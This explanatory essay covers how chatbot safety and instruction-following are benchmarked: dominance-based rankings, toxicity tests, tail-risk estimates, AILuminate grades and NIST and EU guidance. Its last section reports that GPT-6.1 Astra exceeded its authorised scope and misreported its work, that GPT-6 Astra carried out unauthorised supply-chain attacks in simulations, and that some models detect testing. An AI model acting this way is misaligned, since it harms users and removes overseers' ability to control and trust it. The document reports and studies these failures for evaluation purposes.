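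A different sample of prompts might have produced a different order. To allow for this, the method estimates the sampling error by the bootstrap, which treats the observed scores as if they were the population:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from each model's scores at random, putting each score back after drawing it.
2. Recompute every violation ratio and every model's average ratio.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the standard deviation of the difference between each two models' averages.
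4. Give model $i$ a win over model $j$ if $i$'s average ratio is lower by more than a set multiple of that standard deviation.
5. Rank the models by their number of wins, a procedure called a Borda count.

The multiple in step 4 has to allow for the number of comparisons. Twelve models make 132 comparisons, counting each direction separately. If the models were all equally good and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false win, we would expect six or seven false wins. Nitsure and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the comparisons. They divide by $k^2$, or 144, which is slightly stricter than necessary. The correction raises the multiple from about 1.6 to 3.4.

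The printed algorithm appears to contain a mistake that undoes this caution. The standard deviation in step 3 already shrinks as the sample grows, but the algorithm divides it by $\sqrt{n}$ again. With 5,000 samples, the margin would be about 70 times too small, and nearly any difference would count as a win. The researchers' code may not have this mistake. The published rankings have no ties, but that could result from the mistake, from real differences, or from a tie-breaking rule, so the rankings don't show whether the code is correct.

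The algorithm also resamples each model's scores separately, although all the models answered the same prompts. Resampling the prompts, along with every model's replies to them, would use this pairing. In the toxicity data, it would also keep the ten completions of each prompt together instead of treating them as independent observations.

### The instruction-following experiment

Nitsure and colleagues applied the method to 12 models from 2022 and 2023, scoring their answers to the 5,000 MixInstruct test items with eight automatic metrics. These metrics measure how similar an answer is to a reference answer more than how well it follows the instruction.

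The comparison was with mean win rate, which leaderboards such as HELM use. One version is the share of rival models with a lower average score. Another is the share of prompts on which a model does at least as well as every rival. If model A did at least as well as model B on three of four prompts, its win rate against B would be 75% by the second version. Neither version measures how badly a model does when it loses.

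These are the ranks of seven of the models. The last column applies second-order dominance to scores based on ChatGPT's verdicts on pairs of replies.

| Model | Mean win rate, portfolio | First order, portfolio | Second order, portfolio | Second order, ChatGPT scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alpaca | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Vicuna | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| ChatGLM | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
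| Flan-T5 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| StableLM | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| MOSS | 10 | 7 | 8 | 5 |

Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate and fifth when the researchers ranked the models on each metric and merged the rankings, but last by second-order dominance on the portfolio. Nitsure and colleagues conclude that mean win rate can overrate risky models, and point out that the portfolio agrees better with ChatGPT.

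In the published ranks, second-order dominance on the portfolio puts 57 of the 66 pairs of the twelve models in the same order as the ChatGPT scores, compared with 50 for mean win rate on the portfolio. First-order dominance also matches on 57, so the better agreement didn't come from the extra weight that second-order dominance gives to the tail.

Flan-T5 and StableLM account for the whole improvement. Among the other ten models, mean win rate agrees with ChatGPT on 38 of 45 pairs and second-order dominance agrees on 37. This is compatible with the method's purpose of catching the few models with bad tails, but only two models provide evidence that it does so.

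ChatGPT is also a questionable standard. OpenAI's models wrote most of the reference answers that the metrics rely on, so agreement between the portfolio and ChatGPT may partly reflect a shared bias toward those models' style. Converting ChatGPT's verdicts into scores also loses information, because two replies judged equally good and two judged equally bad both contribute zero. A prompt that every model failed therefore looks the same as one that every model handled well.

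Nitsure and colleagues also repeated the ranking with smaller samples. Second-order ranks based on the weighted product became stable with fewer samples than ranks by mean win rate. This is useful to a company with a small test budget, though a stable ranking could still be wrong.

### The toxicity experiment

For toxicity, Nitsure and colleagues took about 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with scores above 0.8 and 10,000 with scores below 0.2, and left out everything in between. The models were three sizes of Llama 2, MPT 30B and Falcon 40B, all from 2023. Each wrote ten completions of every prompt. These are the ranks by second-order relative dominance on the portfolio, with 1 for the least toxic:

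| Prompts | Text scored | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | MPT 30B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Completion | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Non-toxic | Completion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Combined | Completion | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Toxic | Prompt and completion | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Non-toxic | Prompt and completion | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Combined | Prompt and completion | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

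On toxic prompts, scoring the prompt along with the completion moves Llama 2 70B from fourth to first and MPT from first to fourth. When Perspective scores only the completions, MPT also drops from first on toxic prompts to fourth on non-toxic ones. The researchers chose to mix toxic and non-toxic prompts evenly, and that mixture doesn't correspond to any product's users, so the combined ranks don't deserve more weight than the separate ones.

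Nitsure and colleagues observe that toxicity rises with model size in the Llama family on the combined set. This is weak evidence for a general rule because it comes from only three models. When toxic prompts were scored together with their completions, the largest Llama was the least toxic of all five models.

### A reversal in the combined ranking

With prompt and completion scored together, Falcon ranks last in the table on both toxic and non-toxic prompts, but second when the two sets are combined. The reversal is smaller when Perspective scores only the completions, with Falcon last on each set but fourth on the combined set. Nitsure and colleagues don't discuss these reversals, so the following analysis is not theirs.

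Strict dominance can't reverse in this way. Let $G_X(\eta)$ be the share of X's replies that score no higher than $\eta$. X dominates Y at first order if $G_X(\eta)\le G_Y(\eta)$ for every $\eta$, which is equivalent to the definition by quantiles. When two equally large prompt sets are combined,

$$G_X^{\text{combined}}(\eta) = \tfrac12\,G_X^{\text{toxic}}(\eta) + \tfrac12\,G_X^{\text{non-toxic}}(\eta)$$

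If model X's curve is nowhere above model Y's in either set, the average of X's two curves is nowhere above the average of Y's. The same holds for the areas under these curves, which are used to test second-order dominance. So if a Llama model had strictly dominated Falcon on both sets, measured on the same scale, it would also have dominated Falcon on the combined set.

Relative rankings have no such guarantee. Suppose two bots, P and Q, each reply to three prompts in each of two sets:

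| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Combined and sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| P's scores | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 |
| Q's scores | 0.0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 |
| P's first-order violation ratio | 0.47 | 0 | 0.67 |

With two bots, a ratio below 0.5 means first place, so P ranks first on each set separately but second on the two combined. In set 1, Q's worst reply scores 0.3 below P's worst, and squaring makes that gap count heavily. In the combined list, the low scores from set 2 fall between those two scores and split the gap into three gaps of 0.1, whose squares add up to only a third of the square of 0.3.

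Second-order relative rankings can also reverse when sets are combined. The areas accumulate from the worst replies upwards, so a bot with a slightly lower average on the lowest-scoring set carries that deficit into the rest of the combined distribution. It can lose there even if it won on the lowest-scoring set by avoiding the very worst replies.

Something like this may have happened to Falcon, but the cause is unknown. Pooled normalisation may have contributed, because the method recalculates each reply's position for every prompt set. It can't be the whole explanation, since the reversal also appears in the metric-by-metric rankings, which don't use the portfolio. A mistake in the published table could also explain the reversal. The table's four combined rankings with the prompt included have only two different labels, so at least two labels are wrong. The quantile curves for each prompt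 set would show which explanation is right.

### When the scorer is wrong

All of these comparisons assume that the scores are accurate. If Perspective overrates the toxicity of harmless replies that mention identity groups, a bot that often mentions them will have a worse tail, and bootstrapping the same biased scores will still show that difference with high confidence.

First-order dominance still holds if the scorer rates every reply too high but keeps the replies in the right order. Errors that affect one bot's replies more than another's can reverse the result, and focusing on the tail may make this worse. When toxic replies are rare, most flags can be false, so a comparison of tails may mainly compare false alarms.

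### Dominance on several metrics at once

In a portfolio, a reply's good score on one metric can offset its poor score on another. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by several of the same researchers, drops the portfolio and compares models on all the metrics jointly. One model dominates another if their replies can be paired so that every reply from the first model is at least as good as its partner on every metric. The paired replies needn't answer the same prompt.

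Suppose half of bot X's replies are courteous but too long, and the other half are rude but short enough. Half of bot Y's replies meet both rules, and the other half break both. Each bot breaks each rule half the time, so they look identical on either metric alone. But Y's best replies are better than any of X's, and its worst are worse than any of X's, so neither bot dominates.

Finding the best pairing is slow and needs a lot of data when there are many metrics. Rioux and colleagues therefore solve a smoothed version of the problem, with a violation ratio and a bootstrap test like the earlier ones. On MixInstruct, with nine metrics and samples of 100 to 5,000, their method's ranking agreed more closely with ChatGPT's than those from the weighted product or the empirical copula did. They suggest the gain came from capturing how the metrics depend on one another.

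The standard is still ChatGPT, with the same weaknesses as before. The method also uses first-order dominance, which doesn't put extra weight on the worst replies as second-order dominance does. Rioux and colleagues leave a risk-averse version to future work.

### Tail averages instead of ranks

A tail average on the original scale gives each model a figure of its own, which doesn't change when somebody adds a rival. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, used one to compare 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models scored every reply for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability. If $h_i$ is the reply's harm score on dimension $i$, its overall risk is approximately

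$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{4}\log(1-h_i)$$

The main result for each model is the average of $L$ over its worst 5% of prompts (about 45). A higher average is worse.

Gemini 1.5 Pro had a slightly higher mean risk than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.463 against 0.449) but a lower tail average (3.50 against 3.78). The other 54 pairs of models rank in the same order on both measures, so in these data, choosing by the mean would have led to almost the same choices as choosing by the tail average. Abhishek and colleagues report that models with similar means can differ more than twofold in the tail. Their published averages don't support this, because wherever the tail averages differ twofold, the means differ nearly threefold or more.

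Their advice on how to use the results is more convincing. They recommend sorting models into risk tiers rather than ranking them strictly, because the uncertainty ranges of neighbouring models overlap. A company can also set a limit and exclude every model whose tail average exceeds it, which a ranking doesn't allow. But $L$ isn't calibrated to actual harm, so it is hard to know where to set the limit. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also tested, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out safest. The judges weren't told which model had written each reply, but a judge may still favour replies written in its own style.

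Another absolute measure is the probability that a reply exceeds a fixed level of severity. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* estimates this probability for 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it studies excessively long or repetitive replies rather than toxic ones. The probabilities changed substantially with the prompt distribution, and the paper presents them as reference figures for comparing models, not as rates that users would experience.

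The number of replies sampled per prompt can also change such comparisons. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, one model gave harmful replies to fewer requests than another until the researchers sampled 1,000 replies per request, at which point it gave harmful replies to more. The IBM experiment's ten completions per prompt may be too few to reveal such a difference.

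### Estimating the tail with few human labels

Tail averages are expensive to measure well. If people label 200 replies, the worst 5% consists of ten. A classifier can label many thousands, but its errors may be largest among exactly those replies. Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *QuEst*, combine the two sources. Let $T$ be the tail average:

$$\hat T = T_{\text{people}} + \lambda\,\big(T_{\text{classifier, large}} - T_{\text{classifier, small}}\big)$$

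The small sample is the one that people labelled. Suppose people rate 200 of the parcel bot's replies for toxicity, and the worst quarter averages 0.50. The classifier's average for the worst quarter is 0.42 on the same 200 replies and 0.40 on another 20,000. The small sample was apparently a little worse than usual, so with $\lambda=1$ the estimate drops by the difference of 0.02, to 0.48. The method chooses $\lambda$ to minimise the sampling error. If the classifier is useless, $\lambda$ is near zero, which leaves only the human labels.

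Deng and colleagues tested this on eight models' replies to hostile prompts, estimating the average toxicity of each model's worst quarter of replies. The combined estimate was more accurate than one from the small sample alone, and it ranked the models better. It helped most where the two sets of labels agreed closely.

That test used no human labels. It treated scores from Llama 3.1 70B as the truth and combined them with scores from Llama 3.1 8B, which takes less compute to run. If both models overlook polite insults, the combined estimate will not reflect them. If people supplied the labels treated as the truth, the method could correct a classifier's average error in the tail, but only relative to those people's judgments.

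The worst quarter of replies is also a broad category. The worst 1% of 200 labelled replies is only two replies, too few for the confidence intervals, which rely on large-sample approximations. To measure failures that rare, the company would need many more human labels, even with a good classifier.

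## From a test score to a risk in use

A failure rate counts bad replies. To turn it into a risk, the parcel company also has to know how often each failure happens with its own customers, how many failures get past its safeguards and staff, and how much damage the rest do. The expected harm in a month is

$$H = \sum_g n\,r_g\,u_g\,h_g$$

Here $n$ is the number of replies, $r_g$ is the share of them with a failure of kind $g$, $u_g$ is the share of those failures that nobody catches in time, and $h_g$ is the average harm per uncaught failure.

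### A lower failure rate with a higher cost

Suppose the company tries two bots for a month each. Both write 100,000 replies, and no reply breaks more than one rule. All the figures are invented:

| Failure | Bot A | Bot B | Share not caught | Cost of each one not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply too long | 2,000 | 4,880 | 5% | £0.10 |
| Refund promised | 1,000 | 100 | 80% | £20 |
| Customer insulted | 0 | 20 | 100% | Unknown |

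Bot A has the lower failure rate, 3% against B's 5%. But its failures cost about £16,010 a month, while B's cost about £1,620 plus whatever the insults cost. Software can count the words in a reply and trigger a shorter one, so few long replies reach a customer. Most refund promises go undetected because a customer who expects money has no reason to complain until it fails to arrive.

Even without a known price for an insult, the company can work out the price at which its decision would change. B saves about £14,390 and insults 20 people, so A is the better choice only if preventing one insult is worth more than about £720.

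Who bears the loss also matters. The company loses £20 if it honours a mistaken promise, but if it refuses, the customer goes without the money. A company that counts only its own costs could make bot A look harmless by refusing every claim.

An average can also hide who is exposed. If all 20 insults were in the 1,000 replies to customers who write in a second language, the rate for those customers would be 2%, a hundred times the overall rate of 0.02%.

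Safeguards reduce harm more when they miss different things. Two filters that each stop 90% of insults together let through 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they make the same errors. A filter built on the classifier that graded the bot will make nearly the same errors as the test, so polite abuse that got past the test will probably get past the filter too.

### The model, the person and the wider system

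Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divide evaluation into three levels. Capability evaluation examines the AI system and its outputs. Human interaction evaluation examines what happens to the people who use the system or see its outputs. Systemic impact evaluation examines the effects on institutions, the economy and the environment. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, call the first level "critical, but insufficient". Their own example is misinformation, but the levels also fit the two failures here:

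| Level | Not following instructions | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How often does the bot promise a refund? | How often is a reply toxic? |
| Human interaction | Do customers believe the promise and spend the money? | Who gets the insults, and what do they do afterwards? |
| Systemic impact | Do many companies that rent the same model have the same failure at once? | Do some groups stop using services that rely on chatbots? |

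Almost everything in a benchmark score belongs to the first row. A change that improves results at one level can also cause harm at another. Weidinger and colleagues note that toxicity filters can remove a disproportionate share of text from some groups. A stricter filter would lower the bot's toxicity rate, but if it also blocks harmless replies to customers who write in a dialect, those customers get worse service, which shows up only at the second level.

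Weidinger and colleagues say that the three levels together give a comprehensive evaluation. This is optimistic because the framework has no rule for combining their results. If bot A does better in the first row and bot B in the second, the company still has to decide which difference matters more. The third row is also hard to measure, since customers may abandon chatbots for many reasons unrelated to toxicity.

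A pilot study by the US standards agency suggests how much the kind of test can matter. NIST (2025) tested chatbots with fixed prompts, with people trying to break their rules (red teaming), and with people using them for realistic tasks (field testing). The meal planner had to respect the user's diet and other requirements, which makes it partly a test of following instructions. NIST published these example risk scores, where 10 is the worst possible:

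| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV guide that must avoid spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other because each did a different task. But within each row, the scores vary widely with the kind of test. Fixed prompts gave the trip planner and the TV guide their lowest scores and the meal planner its highest. The TV guide scored worse with ordinary testers than with people trying to break it. Each application's overall score equals the highest of its three test scores, which came from a different kind of test for each application.

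These scores are too rough to show which test best predicts harm. The fixed test for the meal planner, for instance, had only eight prompts, including requests for hamburger recipes suitable for someone with a nut allergy or coeliac disease. A more useful idea was to ask field testers, in a questionnaire, how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, since a recipe containing nuts harms nobody if the user notices the mistake and doesn't cook it.

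### Evidence that scores predict harm

There is little direct evidence on whether a bot with a better benchmark score draws fewer complaints. Weidinger and colleagues collected the evaluations of generative AI they knew of up to October 2023 and found few at the second and third levels. They may have missed some, and the count is now three years old, but Yu and colleagues' 2026 review of safety benchmarks suggests the same.

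OpenAI's comparison of its Challenging Prompts with ChatGPT traffic partly links test scores to risk in use. The rate on difficult prompts is useful for finding weaknesses, and the rate in traffic for estimating exposure. At GPT-5.4's traffic rate of 63 harassing replies per 100,000, a service that sends 10 million replies a day would produce about 6,300 harassing ones. But the traffic rate doesn't show whether the person asked for the harassing text, whom it was about, or whether anyone used it against somebody.

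For this reason, testing before release can't replace monitoring afterwards. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, point out that controlled tests don't cover the variety of real use, and that some models have detected that they were being tested. Their report for NIST sorts monitoring into six kinds, including checks on whether a system still works as intended, how people experience it, and what effects it has at large scale. The parcel company could do the first by rechecking the refund rule after every model update. It could do the second by following up with customers who stop replying after a rude message, because a count of complaints would miss people who leave without complaining.

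### How AILuminate turns a rate into a grade

MLCommons, the non-profit that took over Dynabench, grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent. *AILuminate* (2025) describes version 1.0 of the test, which has four steps:

1. The chatbot answers 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards. The prompts imitate malicious or vulnerable users, some of whom give a simple pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.
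2. A group of language models labels each reply as violating the benchmark's rules or not. MLCommons keeps the choice of models secret so that developers can't use the same group as a filter and get a perfect score.
3. The software calculates the share of violating replies, $S$, and divides it by the share for a reference system: $S^* = S/S_{\text{ref}}$.
4. The result determines the grade.

The reference score comes from the two safest open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. MLCommons uses the worse of their two scores.

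| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of replies violate the rules |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

The grade covers only part of toxicity. A reply violates the hate rule if it demeans people for sensitive personal characteristics, but not if it demeans them for their profession or politics. A reply from the parcel bot that called a customer an idiot would probably pass. The villain's dialogue in the novelist's story would probably pass too, because the rules allow characters to say things that the chatbot may not say in its own voice. The hazards don't include failing to follow the operator's instructions, so promising a refund against those instructions wouldn't count.

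The overall grade also doesn't reflect severity, because every violation counts the same. Suppose a chatbot's only violations are 120 hateful replies. It fails 12% of the hate prompts but only 1% of all prompts. If the reference system also fails 1% of all prompts, the chatbot is graded Good. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, and the parcel company should look at the hate grade before the overall one.

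Except for Excellent, the grades are relative. On its results pages, MLCommons defines Good as a competitive level of safety given the current state of the art. A chatbot whose violation rate stays at 1% gets a Good when the reference rate is 1%, but only a Fair if better small models lower the reference rate to 0.6%. Relative grades reward developers for keeping up with the field, but they are less helpful to a buyer who wants to know whether customers are safer than last year.

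*AILuminate* reports that its labelling system often marks acceptable replies as violations, because MLCommons designed it to miss as few real violations as possible. It argues that the same bias in the reference score largely protects the grades. The protection is only partial. Suppose a chatbot's true rate is 0.5% and the reference's is 2%. The ratio is 0.25, which earns a Very Good. If the labelling system catches every violation but also flags 2% of acceptable replies, the measured rates are

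$$0.5\% + 0.02\times 99.5\% \approx 2.5\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\% + 0.02\times 98\% \approx 4.0\%$$

The ratio rises to 0.63, which lowers the grade to Good. A shared false-positive rate pulls every ratio towards 1, which hides real differences between chatbots. With these invented error rates, even a perfect chatbot would have a measured rate of 2% and could never be graded Excellent.

### The case for and against a single grade

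MLCommons offers the overall grade to help answer yes-or-no questions such as "Should I buy this system?", but *AILuminate* states that its list of hazards was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm. The main objection to a single score is that buyers who see only the grade may never learn about this limitation, and so may feel confident about risks that nobody tested.

Company procedures can make this worse. An opinion article in Corporate Compliance Insights warns that an organisation can become skilled at proving it completed an assessment without proving that it assessed the right risk. At the parcel company, a manager could file a grade of Very Good and approve the bot even though the test never checked the refund rule.

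The grade also gives no credit for being useful, so a chatbot that refused every request would be Excellent.

Peter Mattson, the president of MLCommons, defends standard grades by arguing that companies have "no standardized way of evaluating product safety", as quoted in KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate an important benchmark to measure the safety of LLMs*. This argument is serious because, without a common test, each developer can choose the prompts, scorer and summary that suit its own model, and a small buyer can't redo all that work. MLCommons also tries to limit misuse by requiring anyone who quotes an overall grade to name the chatbot, the language, the benchmark version and the date of retrieval.

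The defence is stronger for ruling models out than for approving them. If the company has twenty candidates, a Poor grade for hate is a good reason to drop one. It can then test the remaining few on its own customers' messages, with its own system prompt and filters. But it shouldn't drop a model for a low overall grade without checking the separate hazards, because a model that fails mainly on financial advice may still work well for tracking parcels.

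### What NIST and the EU ask for

NIST published a profile of its risk management framework for generative AI in 2024. Its 2026 drafts focus on how to test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* gives voluntary guidance to organisations that run benchmarks, and mentions buyers among the people who could use the results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives" but considers them useful when time, expertise or money is short.

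A second draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), has the organisation state its objectives and then build a set of tests around them. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The parcel company might begin with "no customer should lose money because of the bot", which would lead it to test refund promises and add up what they cost. This approach suits a particular product better than a general grade does, but two companies with different objectives couldn't compare their results. The comment period ran until 6 October 2026, so the framework may still change.

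NAAIMES (2026), an international best-practice document published in July, explicitly excludes the interpretation of results, as well as adversarial testing and tests of agents. It therefore gives evaluators no guidance on whether, for example, a 3% failure rate is acceptable.

In Europe, the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. Georgetown University's CSET explains that signing is voluntary, but regulators will presume that a provider who follows the code complies with the Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers, so it doesn't cover a parcel company that rents a model.

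The law firm BCLP summarises the chapter's list of model tendencies that can be sources of systemic risk, and three of them bear on the failures discussed here. "Misalignment with human intent" could describe a model that ignores limits set by its user, and "lack of performance reliability" could describe one that follows a rule only some of the time. "Discriminatory bias" overlaps with hateful text about groups. Ordinary rudeness to one customer doesn't clearly fit any of these. The code could therefore give a provider good reason to study instruction-following without covering the parcel company's toxicity problem.

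### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model adhered poorly to instructions in internal tests. The company had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, and for how it told users about its work, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests, the model carried on without asking for permission or didn't accurately disclose what it had done.

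An agent's authorised scope is an instruction about what it may do, so exceeding it is an instruction-following failure. This can be far more severe than an 81-word reply or other wrong text from a chatbot, because an agent can change files or use outside services before anyone reads its output.

The model had improved in another way. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it showed less "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. Jain described the balance between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push through obstacles as difficult. Invented figures for 100 tasks show how a test could miss the problem:

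| Outcome | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Finished within scope | 70 | 80 |
| Finished by exceeding scope | 5 | 15 |
| Gave up | 25 | 5 |

A test that counts finished tasks would show a rise from 75% to 95%, although the new model exceeds its scope three times as often. Inaccurate reporting makes this worse, because users rely on the agent's account of what it did. If users miss 20% of the old model's violations and 40% of the new model's, unnoticed violations rise from one to six per 100 tasks.

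The press reports give no failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, but they do for GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model that OpenAI did release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others depend on) in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests, GPT-6 Astra continued after being told that anything not listed as in scope was off limits.

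That 29.2% is evidence about severity, since it shows what the model can do when it ignores a limit and nothing else stops it. It isn't the rate to expect in use, because the institute tested the model without OpenAI's standard safeguards and in scenarios that most users will never create. The model may also have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

At the end of September, OpenAI planned to investigate why GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse and to keep refining it. OpenAI set the standard and ran the deciding tests. Without the rates, outsiders can't tell how far the new model fell short, or whether the model already on sale would have passed.
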